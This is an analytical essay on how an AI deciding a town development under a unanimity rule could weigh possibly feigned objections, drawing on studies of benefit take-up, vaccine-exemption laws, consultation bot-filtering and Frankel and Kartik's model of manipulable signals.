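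A 20-page planning objection would once have shown that someone cared a great deal, but now it may show only that they asked a chatbot for a thorough letter. An official still has to read it. These accounts don't measure how many complainants are insincere, and someone who sends an inflated letter may believe every word of it, including the parts the chatbot got wrong. Some of the increase may also have nothing to do with AI. New employment tribunal claims by individuals rose 28% in a year, but the number of disputes at work may have risen too.

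Some of the organisations that receive these complaints are considering word limits or fixed forms. This would save reading time but end any attempt to judge people by how much they write. In the town, a limit of one unit would let a feigner object for 4 and gain 16. An AI that adopted such a limit would need another way to deal with feigned objections.

The same tools also help sincere people who write badly, which is the best reply to complaints that AI makes drafting too easy. The head of another MP's office, whose staff were working beyond their contracted hours to keep up, accepted that AI could help people who struggle to put their problems into words. The effort of writing used to filter out spurious complaints, but also serious ones from people who lacked the time, education or fluent English to write them.

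Suppose that, before drafting tools, each unit of documented effort reduced the gain from objecting by 8 for three of the town's harmed residents and by 25 for the other two, who find writing very hard. The AI treated its test as separating sincere people from feigners, but the test also shut out those two weak writers. With the tools, each unit reduces the gain by 3 for all five residents. If the AI now demands six units, the two weak writers each gain 2 instead of nothing, and the three fluent ones each gain 2 instead of 12. The tools have made the test fairer among sincere objectors, but their combined gain has fallen from 36 to 10.

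Drafting tools therefore help sincere objectors if the AI assessing objections reads them only to learn what the harm is. If it counts pages as proof of sincerity, the tools start a contest in which honest people spend most of their compensation. Media Drum World describes similar guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information requests in Britain. Under that guidance, a request drafted by AI is still a request, and lawyers who have read it say officials should help the person refine the request instead of refusing it. Similarly, the AI can still learn from an objection written by a chatbot which bedroom window to measure the noise at.

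## When objectors stop objecting

A harmed resident who has to prove that she is sincere may decide that objecting isn't worth the trouble. The examination might cost her an afternoon's pay, involve questions about her health and sleep, and end with the AI disbelieving her. She will object only if

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance she expects of being believed, *V* is what she gains if the AI believes her, and *c* is the burden of being examined. This participation condition applies to feigners too, and the purpose of discounting is to make them give up. But sincere people may also give up, and the AI's records won't show that cost.

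Suppose a buyout still pays 20, and the examination is as burdensome to a harmed resident as losing 15. If the AI wrongly discounts 10% of sincere objections, objecting brings in 18 on average and leaves her 3 better off. If it wrongly discounts 30%, objecting brings in 14 and leaves her 1 worse off, so she stays silent and puts up with the noise unpaid. She will object only if she expects the rate to be below 25%. If her neighbours' stories convince her that it is 30%, she will stay silent even if it is actually 10%.

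A coached feigner finds the examination easier because he has rehearsed. Suppose it is a burden of 5 to him and the coach charges 3. Suppose also that the stricter check, the one with 30% false discounts, catches 40% of coached feigners instead of 20%. His average gain falls from 8 to 4, so he keeps objecting. If he had no coach and the stricter check caught 80% of feigners like him, he would lose 1 on average and give up. The stricter check therefore stops uncoached feigners from objecting, as intended, but also stops the harmed resident.

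Some harmed residents will find the examination harder than others. Suppose the burdens on the five residents are 4, 8, 12, 15 and 17. They all object when the false discount rate is 10%, but the two with the highest burdens drop out at 30%. Sincere objections then make up 3 of 23 instead of 5 of 25. If the AI responded by becoming more sceptical, and the false discount rate rose to 50%, a third resident would drop out. Those who find it hardest to explain themselves would drop out first, and they are also among the people most likely to be wrongly disbelieved.

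### Who gives up when claiming gets harder

Some of the best evidence on who gives up comes from public benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closing since 2000 of 118 American Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who is disabled. They compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Nothing they measured consistently predicted when an office would close, so the timing was close to random.

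Applications fell by 10% after a closing, and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. If examiners' standards stayed the same, nearly 80% of the lost applications would have succeeded, compared with about 55% in the comparison areas. Deshpande and Li also grouped applicants by how their claims ended.

| Outcome of the claim | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 4.8% |
| Refusal at first, then success on appeal | 34% |
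| Immediate success, with recovery expected or possible | 17% |
| Immediate success, with recovery not expected | 3.3% |

The largest fall was among people with valid claims that examiners tend to reject at first. A resident whose harm is real but hard to prove is in a similar position. People with the most severe disabilities could be fairly confident of success, which may be why the extra trouble deterred few of them. It is harder to explain why so few people with unsuccessful claims dropped out, since they had the least to gain. Perhaps they didn't know how poor their chances were.

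Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school but by only 5% among college graduates. The number of applicants with a representative rose by 26%, though few had one to begin with. The added burdens were modest. On average, visitors drove 10 minutes longer and waited about 5 minutes longer at an office, and offices took 3 more days to process an application.

The closings took away help without making examiners more sceptical, so they show the effect of a rise in *c*, not a fall in *p*. Examiners were also judging the severity of applicants' disabilities rather than their sincerity, and many of the applicants they refused were probably honest. Whether the closings did harm also depends on who deserves disability benefits. Using the government's standard for who deserves them, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings' costs to society were 5.4 times their advantages.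 If only the most severely disabled people deserve help, the closings did more good than harm.

### When a burden keeps out the right people

In an Indonesian experiment, a small burden mostly discouraged people who didn't qualify. For *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government on a programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year for up to six years. In 200 villages, officials drew up a list of households that might be poor and visited them to ask about their homes and possessions. In another 200, families had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to answer the same questions. Applying cost a household about $1.70 on average, including lost working time.

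Where families had to apply, 61% of households near the bottom of the consumption scale did so, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% near the top. The families who received money were about 20% poorer than recipients in the other villages, where officials chose whom to visit. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received benefits where families had to apply, compared with 7% in the other villages. Still, about four in ten households near the bottom of the scale never applied.

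Richer families seem to have stayed away mainly because they expected to fail. A household in the middle of the consumption scale had only a 3.6% chance of passing the test, so even a short trip was hardly worth making. Alatas and colleagues built a model of the decision to apply and used it to simulate what would happen if everyone expected the same chance of success. In villages with a distant registration site, the original model predicted that 72% of families below the poverty line and 35% of those above it would apply. With equal chances, the figures were 47% and 46%, so the trip no longer separated the two groups.

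This is a problem for an AI whose examination coached people can pass. Under the milder check, a coached feigner has an 80% chance of being believed, compared with 90% for a sincere resident. The feigner therefore has little reason to stay away, and an extra burden mostly deters whoever finds it harder to bear.

Explaining the test in detail would also make it less effective. Organisers in Indonesia told villagers that the programme was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions, but kept the exact formula secret. Alatas and colleagues estimated that about half of households understood which possessions mattered. If everyone had, more families who weren't very poor but could pass the test would have applied, and the families receiving money would have been about 5% better off on average.

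Whom a burden deters also depends on the kind of burden. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tedious application could keep out people who don't need help, because their time is worth more. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that by the same reasoning, an application can keep out people who do need help if the forms are hard to understand, because less able people struggle more with them. An American disability claim involves extensive paperwork and medical records, while an Indonesian family had to make a trip and answer questions about its house. An AI that asks for a careful written account of someone's distress is closer to the American case.

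The two studies also compared different things. In Indonesia, asking people to apply improved the selection compared with a list that missed many poor families, whereas the American closings made an existing application process harder. Alatas and colleagues tested something similar to the closings by varying the distance to the registration site. About 15% more families applied when the site was nearby, but rich and poor responded about equally, so a longer trip reduced the number of applicants without improving the selection.

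From 2011, parents in Washington State who wanted to exempt a child from school vaccine requirements had to get counseling and a signed form from a licensed health care provider. The exemption rate fell by about 40%, or 2.9 percentage points, and coverage rose for every required vaccine except hepatitis B. But these figures don't show why parents stopped claiming exemptions. Some may have changed their minds after the counseling, and some may have claimed exemptions earlier only because it was convenient. Others may have felt just as strongly as before but been unwilling to go through the counseling. If an AI asked objectors to attend a meeting and objections fell, it would be just as hard to tell why.

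### Objections that move elsewhere

People who stop objecting in one way may start objecting in another. In 2016, California stopped letting parents refuse school vaccines because of personal beliefs, but still allowed medical exemptions. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends before the law. Nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.4 percentage points, while medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points and measles vaccine coverage by 3.3. In a separate comparison of counties, medical exemptions offset more of the decline, rising by 2.4 points while nonmedical exemptions fell by 3.9.

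The number of kindergartners with medical exemptions rose from 931 in 2015 to 4,812 in 2018, according to California Health & Human Services. The American Academy of Pediatrics noted that local health officials had told researchers they were concerned about reports of doctors advertising exemptions online for a fee. Some of the exempted children may have had genuine medical reasons that their parents hadn't needed to give when a personal-belief exemption was easier to get.

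Parents could also use independent study or homeschooling. *Elimination of Nonmedical Immunization Exemptions in California and School-Entry Vaccine Status* found that these routes and medical exemptions largely offset the decline in personal-belief exemptions. Much of the improvement in vaccination came instead from a drop in the number of children whom schools admitted on condition that they catch up on vaccines later.

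In 2021, California tightened its rules on medical exemptions. By the 2023–24 school year, only 0.1% of kindergartners had a permanent one, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2023-2024*. But the share who lacked required vaccines and were in independent study, home-based private schools or special education, where the requirements didn't apply, had grown from 0.5% in 2016–17 to 2.7%. The department doesn't know how much of this growth came from the expansion of independent study during the pandemic. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no increase in homeschooling associated with the 2016 law, so families weren't using every available way around the requirements.

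In New York, by contrast, medical exemptions fell slightly after the state ended nonmedical ones in 2019, according to a study of 3,632 schools outside New York City by Correira, Kamstra and colleagues (2024), *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake*. They suggest this was because the state also tightened its rules on medical exemptions, whereas California's law had initially broadened them to cover reasons such as family medical history. Many New York families did comply, as vaccine coverage rose by 0.9 percentage points in public schools and 5.5 points in private ones.

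These laws closed a route to everyone, sincere or not, and the families who had used it risked losing a school place. The laws therefore show which other routes objectors may take, but not how many people would switch if an AI merely discounted objections it doubted. In the town, a resident who expects the AI to dismiss her complaint about noise might report headaches instead, hire a lawyer or block the builders' entrance. The AI would then record one fewer complaint about noise, although she opposed the project as much as before.

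### Why silence looks like success

Under the unanimity rule, the AI goes ahead if no objection stands, so it treats silence as consent. This is reasonable when objecting is easy, but when people have to go through a burdensome examination to object, their silence may mean only that they expect objecting to leave them worse off.

Suppose all 5 harmed residents find the examination a burden of 15, and all 20 feigners have a coach. The table shows the average results of the two checks.

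| | Milder check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Objections received | 25 | 20 |
| Feigned objections accepted | 16 | 12 |
| Sincere objections accepted | 4.5 | 0 |
| Sincere objections wrongly discounted | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cost of buyouts | 410 | 240 |
| Left over from the project | 40 | 210 |

Under the stricter check, all the money now goes to feigners and the harmed residents get nothing, but the check still looks better by every measure the AI can easily see. It leads to fewer objections and lower payouts, and preserves more of the project's value. Even a perfect audit of the discounted objections would support the stricter check, because none of them are sincere.

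The AI would also have received 20 objections if 5 feigners had given up and all the harmed residents had stayed. If it expects the stricter check to deter feigners, it will probably take the drop as proof that the check works. It might then learn what sincerity sounds like from the objections it accepted, all of which would come from coached feigners.

### Finding out who stayed silent

Records of objections can't reveal this mistake, because the people who matter aren't in them. Deshpande and Li had a similar problem, since they couldn't identify people who never applied. They used the success rate of those who did. If examiners' standards don't change, a burden improves the selection of applicants only if

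(1 + Δ*R*) / (1 + Δ*A*) > 1,

where Δ*R* is the proportional change in the number of people who receive benefits and Δ*A* is the change in the number who apply. For the office closings, this was 0.84/0.90, or about 0.93, so the selection got worse.

An AI that applied this test to its own decisions might miss the problem. Suppose it keeps the milder check but makes the examination longer. The burden on harmed residents rises from 15 to 19, so all 5 of them stop objecting. If the coached feigners keep objecting, the share of objections the AI accepts falls only from 82% to 80%. The AI needs evidence of harm that doesn't depend on its own judgments of sincerity.

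One way to get this evidence is to survey people before they have any reason to exaggerate. Alatas and colleagues arranged interviews with 3,998 households about their spending and possessions before anyone in the area had heard of the experiment, so they could tell which poor families later failed to apply. In the town, an interviewer could ask a random sample of residents about their health, working hours and sleep before the AI announced the project. The AI could then check whether the people most likely to suffer from the noise objected. It would have to keep the answers out of decisions about individual payments, or residents would have a reason to feign harm in later surveys as well.

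The AI could also ask people why they didn't object. Alatas and colleagues asked 237 people in a follow-up survey why they hadn't applied, and only one cited embarrassment about being considered poor. A similar survey in the town could distinguish residents who expect no harm from those who didn't know about the project, complained elsewhere or thought the AI wouldn't believe them. With the stricter check, 80 residents stay silent, including the 5 harmed ones. A random sample of 20 of the 80 would have a 77% chance of including at least one harmed resident.

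A survey can still miss residents who stayed silent because they feared the AI's questions, since they may not want to answer more of them. An independent interviewer would probably learn more. The AI could also test whether the length of its examination deters objectors by using a shorter one on a random half of the streets. If more residents with measurable noise at their windows objected on those streets, the longer examination had been keeping harmed people away.

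## Judging case by case or following a fixed rule

An AI that learns its sincerity check has deterred harmed residents from objecting, or has let through too many insincere objections, will want to change the check. If it is free to do so, objectors will adapt to each new version. Committing to a fixed rule for discounting objections would interrupt this cycle.

### How a cue loses its value

Suppose the AI notices that residents who will really lose sleep tend to mention the hour at which existing noise wakes them. Of the town's 5 harmed residents, 4 mention an hour, and so do 4 of the 20 feigners. An objection that mentions an hour is therefore 50% likely to be sincere, compared with 20% for objections in general, so the AI starts to believe these and ignore the rest.

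Coaches work this out, and soon all 20 feigners mention an hour. Now only 4 of the 24 objections that mention an hour are sincere, or about 17%. The one objection that doesn't mention an hour comes from a harmed resident whom nobody coached. It is certain to be sincere, but the AI ignores it until revising its rule. If the AI then starts trusting people who omit the hour, the coaches will tell their clients to omit it.

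Something similar has happened to the town's sincerity check, which caught 60% of feigned objections until coaching cut the figure to 20%. Suppose the AI tightens the check so that it catches half of the coached feigners, slightly more than the 40% assumed for the stricter check discussed earlier. It still wrongly discounts 30% of sincere objections. If nobody gives up objecting, these are the averages:

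| | Feigned objections standing | Sincere objections standing | Cost of buyouts | Left over | Spent on coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value rule | 20 | 5 | 500 | Project stops | 0 |
| Original check | 8 | 4.5 | 250 | 200 | 0 |
| Original check, with coaching | 16 | 4.5 | 410 | 40 | 60 |
| Tightened check, with coaching | 10 | 3.5 | 270 | 180 | 60 |

Tightening the check saves the AI 140, with 120 from refusing feigners and 20 from refusing harmed residents, so it looks like a clear improvement given how people are behaving at that moment. But the town is worse off in every respect than before coaching began. The AI pays two more feigners and one fewer harmed resident, and the feigners have spent 60 on coaches. The chance that the AI disbelieves at least one of the 5 harmed residents has risen from 41% to 83%.

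With checking, buyouts still cost 270 instead of 500, and the project can go ahead. That saving may shrink as coaches study the new check. If they bring its catch rate back down to 20% and the check still discounts 30% of sincere objections, buyouts will cost 390. The AI will then pay almost as much as it did before it tightened the check, and one more harmed resident will go unpaid.

### Where case-by-case revision settles

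This cycle can settle. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out where it can do so and whether a decision maker would do better to commit to a rule in advance. Their examples were search engines that rank websites and banks that use credit scores, but their model also suits an AI that must judge how strongly a project affects each objector.

Each objector has a true strength of objection, η, and a skill at display, γ. The AI sees only her display, *x*, such as a written account of what the noise would do to her. It gives displays a weight of β, so if she exaggerates by an amount *b*, the AI judges her objection to be stronger by β*b*. If the exaggeration costs her *b*²/(2γ) in effort, she does best to exaggerate by βγ, and her display is

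*x* = η + βγ.

People therefore exaggerate more when the AI gives displays more weight, and skilled people exaggerate most.

In Frankel and Kartik's main numerical example, strength and skill are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The AI corrects for average exaggeration by adding or subtracting a constant, so only differences from the average matter. With η and γ measured from their averages, the AI's error about an objector is

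β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η.

The average of the squared error, called the loss, is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The term (1 − β)² comes from responding too little to real differences between people. The term β⁴ comes from mistaking skill for strength. It grows quickly because a higher weight β makes people exaggerate more and also makes the AI respond more to the exaggeration.

| Weight on displays | Loss from neglecting real differences | Loss from rewarding skill | Total loss |
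|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring displays) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best fixed rule) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where revision settles) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 (face value) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, taking displays at face value is no more accurate than ignoring them. A strict face-value rule could be even less accurate, because it wouldn't correct for average exaggeration.

Under discretionary discounting, the AI looks at how people currently behave and chooses the weight that best predicts true strength. In statistics, this is the covariance of display and strength divided by the variance of displays. Here the covariance is 1 and the variance is 1 + β², so the best weight is 1/(1 + β²). An AI that began with a weight of 1 would cut it to 0.5. People would then exaggerate less, which would make displays more reliable, and the AI would raise the weight to 0.8. It would go on to 0.61,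 then 0.73, in smaller and smaller swings. The swings end when the weight is already the best response to the behavior it causes:

β = 1/(1 + β²), or β³ + β = 1, which gives β ≈ 0.68.

An AI that commits to a weight can instead allow for people's reactions before it chooses. It minimises the loss directly by setting the slope of (1 − β)² + β⁴ to zero:

−2(1 − β) + 4β³ = 0, or 2β³ + β = 1, which gives β ≈ 0.59.

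The lower weight is better because it changes what people show the AI. At a weight of 0.68, the AI makes the best possible use of the displays it receives, so all of the 0.32 loss comes from skill obscuring strength. At 0.59, people exaggerate less, and that part of the loss falls to 0.26. The AI makes slightly too little use of the displays, but this adds only 0.03.

At face value, the display of a resident with true strength 1 above average and average skill looks identical to that of a neighbour with average strength and skill 1 above average. At a weight of 0.59, the AI judges the harmed resident's strength to be 0.59 above average and her skilled neighbour's to be only 0.35 above.

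### Responding less without accusing anyone

Frankel and Kartik's result is a reason for the AI to respond less to displays, without distrusting particular people or deciding that anyone is lying. The weight of 0.59 is the same for every objector. An eloquent account gets less of an advantage over a plain one, and the AI relies more on what it would expect of an average person. Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most for the evidence that is easiest to manipulate. For example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history if that is harder to manipulate than the share of her available credit she uses. In the town, the AI could give less weight to vivid descriptions of distress and relatively more to the distance between a bedroom and the building site.

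The town's AI could also reduce the reward for passing its check. Suppose it goes back to the original check and commits to paying 13 for an objection it doubts and 20 for one it believes. Coaching raises a feigner's chance of passing by 40 percentage points, but passing now pays only 7 more, so coaching is worth 2.8 and nobody buys it at a price of 3.

Buyouts then cost 412.5 on average, almost the same as the 410 the AI paid when it ignored doubted objections and everyone had a coach. The harmed residents receive 96.5 between them instead of 90, and nobody spends money on coaching. The tightened check costs much less, at 270, but it pays the harmed residents only 70. The generous rule also rewards feigners with 15.8 each on average. Only 37.5 is left over from the project, so three more feigners would make it unaffordable. Frankel and Kartik's model leaves out this danger because the number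 of people in it doesn't depend on the rule.

### How much a fixed rule gains

In the numerical example, the best fixed rule reduces the loss by about 9% compared with case-by-case revision. Nearly all the improvement over taking objections at face value comes from adjusting for manipulation at all, which the AI can do under either approach.

Committing to a fixed rule helps more when the people with the strongest objections are the worst at displaying them. If the correlation between strength of objection and skill at displaying it is −0.5 instead of zero, case-by-case revision settles at a loss of 0.53, and the best fixed rule reduces it by about 19%, to 0.43. Frankel and Kartik also describe an extreme case in which case-by-case revision does hardly better than ignoring displays, while the best fixed rule is almost perfectly accurate. The best weight in that case is above 1, because people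 with weak objections exaggerate most, which makes real differences look smaller than they are. It is still lower than the weight that revision settles on, so "respond less" means responding less than the AI would case by case, which can still be more than taking displays at face value.

Several of the assumptions may fail in practice. One is that the AI's rule is linear, so each extra unit of display adds the same amount to the judged strength. In slides for a talk on the paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020) note that more complicated rules can typically do better, though simple ones are easier to verify. Another is that people differ in how strongly they respond to the rule. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the AI could subtract it and recover the truth.

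The AI in the model aims only for accuracy. If it also aimed to spare people the effort of exaggerating, it should give displays even less weight. Calculating the right weight requires knowing how much people vary in skill, and revising a weight case by case requires learning the true strength of at least some objections, which may be impossible. Frankel and Kartik's results are theoretical, though they mention a field experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight on a related method.

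A fixed rule can also go out of date. Suppose drafting tools double the amount by which everyone exaggerates at any given weight, so that the loss becomes (1 − β)² + 4β⁴. Case-by-case revision would now settle at a weight of 0.5, with a loss of 0.5. The best fixed weight would be about 0.42, with a loss of 0.46, but an AI that kept its old weight of 0.59 would have a loss of 0.65, making it less accurate than one that revised case by case. The AI could announce dates on which it will revise the rule, provided that each time it chooses the weight that will work best after people react, not the one that best fits the displays it has already seen.

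### Why a fixed rule is tempting to break

After people have responded to a weight of 0.59, their displays are more reliable, and the weight that best predicts true strength is 0.74. The AI could reduce its loss from 0.29 to 0.26 by switching to 0.74 at the last moment. A harmed resident could fairly complain that 0.59 gives her evidence too little weight, and anyone who reviewed only her case would agree.

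But if people expect the AI to switch, they will exaggerate as much as they would under the higher weight. Their displays will become less reliable, and the AI's revisions will lead back to 0.68 and a loss of 0.32. To benefit from its rule, the AI must convince people that it will keep treating evidence as weaker than it is.

Someone else could hold the AI to that promise. Frankel and Kartik describe work by Ian Ball in which an intermediary combines several kinds of data into one score, and the decision maker sees only the score. Similarly, a separate body could set the rule for scoring objections and withhold the original statements from the AI, so the AI would have no evidence for making exceptions. But the AI also couldn't notice that a resident needed a correct map more than she needed money.

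Competition makes it harder to commit to a fixed rule. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single college has little influence on how hard students study for an admissions test, so each college will use the scores as fully as it can, and admissions as a whole become less accurate. If many AI systems judged the same residents' objections, each would likewise have reason to use displays fully, though all of them would do better if a regulator made them use displays less.

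### When the same people object for years

Frankel and Kartik's objector makes one display, but an organised group may deal with the AI for years. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, modeled an investor who watches a startup's performance reports, wants to keep it only if it is good, and can end the relationship when an opportunity arises. The founder of a bad startup can pay to make its reports look like those of a good one, but random events also affect the reports, so the investor can never be sure whether the startup is good.

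When a residents' association objects to one project after another, the AI heeds it until the association seems too likely to be faking its objections, and then ignores it permanently. An association that is faking can work to make its record look sincere.

In one of Ekmekci and colleagues' numerical examples, the founder inflates reports only while the investor thinks there is between a 20% and a 63% chance that the startup is bad. Outside that range, the founder either has little to fear or has little reputation left to save. Inflation peaks when the investor puts the chance at about 57%, the point at which the investor would pull out, so reports often improve just before the relationship ends. An AI might likewise receive unusually well-documented objections from an association shortly before deciding to stop listening to it.

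As both sides become very patient, the investor learns nothing useful from the reports, provided the founder becomes patient at least as fast as the investor. The investor can't promise not to use a bad report later, so a patient founder inflates reports almost all the time. An AI that remembers everything and can revise its opinion at any moment could create the same problem. A patient group can cancel out the AI's attempts to learn about it, much as the association in Min and Ederer's model lied more as detection improved.

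More precise reports and faster decisions both seem helpful, but either can therefore leave the investor worse off. When she can act quickly, extremely precise reports lead the founder to inflate them so much that she does no better than she would with no reports. Acting faster can also hurt because, when she decides slowly, the founder knows that one bad report won't end the relationship. An AI that reviewed an association's reputation only every few years might learn more than one that updated it after every objection.

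This result probably doesn't apply to most residents, who will object once or twice and have little reputation to protect. It may also be too pessimistic about associations. In the model, the reports matter only as evidence, so the investor gains nothing from a bad startup's effort to look good. But if an association can look sincere only by raising mostly real grievances, the AI benefits from that effort even if it never learns what the association is really like.

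### Keeping the check secret

Coaches can't easily prepare people for a check they don't understand, so the AI might keep its methods secret. The organisers of the Indonesian poverty programme kept their formula secret, which seems to have excluded some families who weren't very poor.

But coaches can learn from results. Suppose a coach has two scripts and doesn't know which is better. The AI accepts 80% of feigned objections that use one and 40% of those that use the other. If the coach gives each script to ten clients, there is about a 96% chance that the better script will succeed with more of them. To prevent this, the AI would have to hide its decisions as well as its methods, and it can hardly hide from people whether it has paid them.

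Secrecy also hurts honest people. A harmed resident can't correct a mistake if she doesn't know what made the AI doubt her. If the rule is secret, people also can't tell whether the AI is following the rule it committed to. In Frankel and Kartik's model, people exaggerate less because they know that displays carry little weight. They wouldn't hold back if they suspected that the AI secretly gave displays more weight.

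### Making the check unpredictable

The AI could publish its methods but choose among them at random. Suppose it has four checks that look for different things, each of which catches 60% of uncoached feigners and wrongly discounts 10% of sincere objections, and it draws one at random for each objection. Coaching costs 3 per check. Coaching for a particular check used to be worth 8 to a feigner, but is now worth 2 because it helps only one time in four. Coaching for all four is worth 8 but costs 12. Nobody pays for either, and the AI disbelieves no more harmed residents than before.

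Some theoretical work supports this idea. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue that random decisions can make classification more accurate and reduce what people spend on manipulation. They also cite Perez-Richet and Skreta (2018) on the benefits of noisy tests when people can manipulate them.

Four good checks would be hard to find, because the language models tested earlier barely beat chance. AI assistants could also make the draw pointless. If an assistant can prepare a feigner for all four checks at a cost of 3, coaching is again worth 8 and everyone will buy it. Two residents with the same harm could also write the same objection and get different answers because of the draw. The AI could tell the loser that the procedure was fair, but it couldn't give her a reason that applied to her and not to her neighbour.

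The AI also has to commit in advance to choosing checks at random. Otherwise, once the objections have arrived, it might find that one of the four checks would work best on them and use it for everybody. Coaches who expect this would need to prepare people only for that check. An outside body could run the draw, or the AI could publish a record that lets people verify it afterwards.

### Removing fake people

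Governments already use automated filters on public input, but the clearest example removed computer-generated replies and didn't judge real people's motives. In late 2023, the UK government asked the public about new restrictions on tobacco and vapes. According to its response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), it received 118,756 replies and excluded 90,835 of them, or 76%, because they came from automated programs. The excluded replies didn't follow the route people take when filling in the form by hand, and many were duplicates sent in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses.

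Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore later studied the episode in *Tobacco Control*. They found that almost all the automated replies opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and that removing them reversed the apparent balance of opinion, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Of all the replies, 81.3% opposed restrictions, but 79.6% of those left after the removal supported them, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the study, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). The automated replies contained no written comments, and all but two answered only three questions.

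An AI that accepted every submission would have faced tens of thousands of objections sent by programs rather than people. An objection is a person's statement, so removing these submissions doesn't count as discounting objections. Even a strict rule of taking objections at face value requires some way to check that the objectors exist. But the evidence that exposed these programs wouldn't have exposed a person who filled in the form by hand and lied about her reasons, so the filter's success isn't evidence that software can judge sincerity.

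The department also kept its detection methods secret. Maani and Gilmore asked for the replies under freedom of information law. After two refusals, they received the content of the automated replies but not the technical data behind the classification, so nobody outside the department can check how many real people it excluded by mistake. The pattern the department describes makes large errors seem unlikely, but they may become more likely as more people use AI assistants to fill in forms. An assistant might submit a sincere resident's answers much faster than she could type them, making them look like part of an automated campaign.

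IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* notes that stricter identity checks could make it harder for genuine respondents to take part, and that local councils may lack the means to screen replies at all.

The same consultation also applied a fixed rule to real people. The government asked all respondents whether they had links to the tobacco industry, and 307 said they did. It summarised their views but didn't consider them when deciding policy, citing an international treaty that requires it to protect health policy from the industry. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK* notes that other consultations have done the same, though practice has varied over time and across the UK.

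This rule is easy to announce and apply because officials don't have to judge anyone's sincerity. But it also makes them ignore sincere people, including some who support the government's plans. Of the respondents with tobacco links who answered the question, 53% supported a ban on buying tobacco for people below the legal age. The rule also relies on respondents to declare their links, so it affects only those who answer honestly.

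### When real people repeat a campaign's words

A campaign that recruits real people is harder to classify. In 2026, the Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS investigated a European Commission consultation on tobacco rules and concluded that AI had written about 30% of the responses (Torbidoni, 2026, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*). The anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac says in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* that almost all of these came from one tool developed by Philip Morris International. The company promoted the tool with posters in tobacconists' shops and emails to customers, and named itself only in small print.

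*Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, from DutchNews.nl, reports that the company called the campaign a legitimate contribution to democracy and denied steering people's answers. Dutch lung specialists complained that the tool helped opponents of the rules build their arguments but offered nothing to supporters. Users could have been sincere under either account. As with the copied vaccine letters, a filter that removed every AI-written response would also discount people who believed what they submitted.

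People who want to dismiss a campaign may also call its supporters fake. A commentary in The Critic defends the people who responded to an EU consultation on nicotine taxes. It accepts that consumers and retailers shared the link and sometimes suggested what to write, but says there was no evidence that the responses came from bots. It also says that a 2021 consultation on corporate governance received 473,461 responses, and that one analysis traced 99.9% of them to copy-and-paste forms from large campaign groups. Génération Sans Tabac, by contrast, describes some contributions to EU policymaking as fraudulent. Both have a stake in the argument, but a written rule would at least make an AI treat copied letters from a health charity and a tobacco company the same way.

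The social network X uses another kind of rule in Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to posts. Users rate proposed notes, and a published algorithm uses their past ratings to estimate how their views differ. It favours notes that people with different views find helpful, so a large group of like-minded raters has limited influence. This doesn't require judging whether any rater is sincere, although someone could try to manipulate the result by rating unrelated notes as her opponents would.

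Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree would be a poor way to weigh objections under a unanimity rule. The town's 5 harmed residents may all live on the same street, and people elsewhere, who won't hear the noise, have no reason to support them. The AI could then dismiss the minority that the veto was supposed to protect.

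## Rules that do not depend on judging motives

An AI can also change what people gain by objecting, instead of judging their motives. If people gain nothing from a false objection, the AI's ability to recognise one matters much less. Several existing rules work this way, though they weren't designed for an AI that pays people to drop their objections.

### Checking only the claims that change the decision

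In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) studied a decision maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo. She wants to maximize total gains minus total harms, but only each person knows what he would gain or lose. She can't pay anyone. She can check any person's claim at a cost *c*, and the check reveals the truth.

Suppose the AI follows the rule that Erlanson and Kleiner prove is best. A resident can object without giving details, and her objection gets a preset weight. Or she can claim a specific harm, and her objection's weight is the size of that harm minus *c*. Supporters have the same two options. The plan goes ahead if the weights in favour add up to more than the weights against. The AI checks a specific claim only if it is decisive, meaning that the claimant got her way and wouldn't have if she had given no details. If the check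 shows the claim is false, the decision goes against her.

For example, a plan affects three people. One would gain 3 and another would gain 5, and both support it without giving details. A vote without details counts as 4 for or against the plan, so their support totals 8. A check costs 2. The table shows what happens to the third person, who opposes the plan.

| Her real harm | What she submits | Weight against | Does the AI check? | Result |
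|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bare objection | 4 | No | Plan goes ahead |
| 3 | False claim of 11 | 9 | Yes | Plan goes ahead |
| 9 | True claim of 9 | 7 | No | Plan goes ahead |
| 11 | True claim of 11 | 9 | Yes | Plan stops |

She gains nothing by lying, because the AI checks any claim big enough to change the result. In the third row, the plan does slightly more harm than good, but stopping it would save only 1, and the AI would spend 2 on a check. This is why the rule subtracts the amount spent on checking from each claim.

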